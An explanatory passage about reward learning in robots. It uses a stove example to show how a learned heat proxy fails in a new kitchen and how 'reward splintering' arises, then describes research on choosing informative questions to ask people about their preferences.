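Suppose the training kitchens all have traditional electric stoves. The dial setting, the ring's glow and the surface temperature rise and fall together, so the robot can use any of them as its measure of heat. The robot then moves to a kitchen with an induction hob, where the dial is at maximum (1), nothing glows (0) and the surface is only warm (0.3). If the true weight on clearance is 2h, where h is heat, these readings give weights of 2, 0 and 0.6 respectively. The detour is better only if the weight exceeds two thirds, so the robot would choose it only if it measured heat by the dial setting.

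A robot refines its model when it begins to distinguish situations that it previously treated as the same. A reward defined on the old features can then have several extensions to the new ones. The reward splinters if at least two natural extensions agree in all the old situations but disagree in some of the new ones. The robot can detect this disagreement without knowing which extension is right, and can reasonably respond by becoming cautious or asking for help.

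"Natural" is hard to define. A rule that uses surface temperature on weekdays and the dial on Sundays could also fit all the training data, and if such rules counted as natural, every reward would splinter all the time. A preference for simple rules excludes most of them, but someone has to decide how simple a rule must be.

### Asking a person

A robot can't learn the right weight through caution alone, so recent work studies when it should ask questions and what it should ask. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot asks a question only if its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high right after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.

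The same principle can be used to choose a question about the stove. If b = 0 and b = 2 are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Asking someone to compare the two paths past a cold stove provides 0 bits, because b has no effect there. The same comparison past a hot stove provides about 0.06 bits, since people choose the direct path 60% of the time under one value of b and 31% under the other. The robot would need many such answers to learn which value is correct, whereas one reliable answer to "Does distance matter when the stove is hot?" would provide the full bit.

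*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines comparisons with this kind of direct guidance. The robot works out which features a person's earlier teaching covered poorly, aims its comparison questions at those features, and explains to the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, choosing questions this way did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

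A robot trained around cold stoves could use such a method to ask about hot ones, but only if it has a thermometer. Without one, the first sign of trouble might be a person pushing the arm away from a glowing burner. The robot would probably conclude that this person wants more clearance from every stove.
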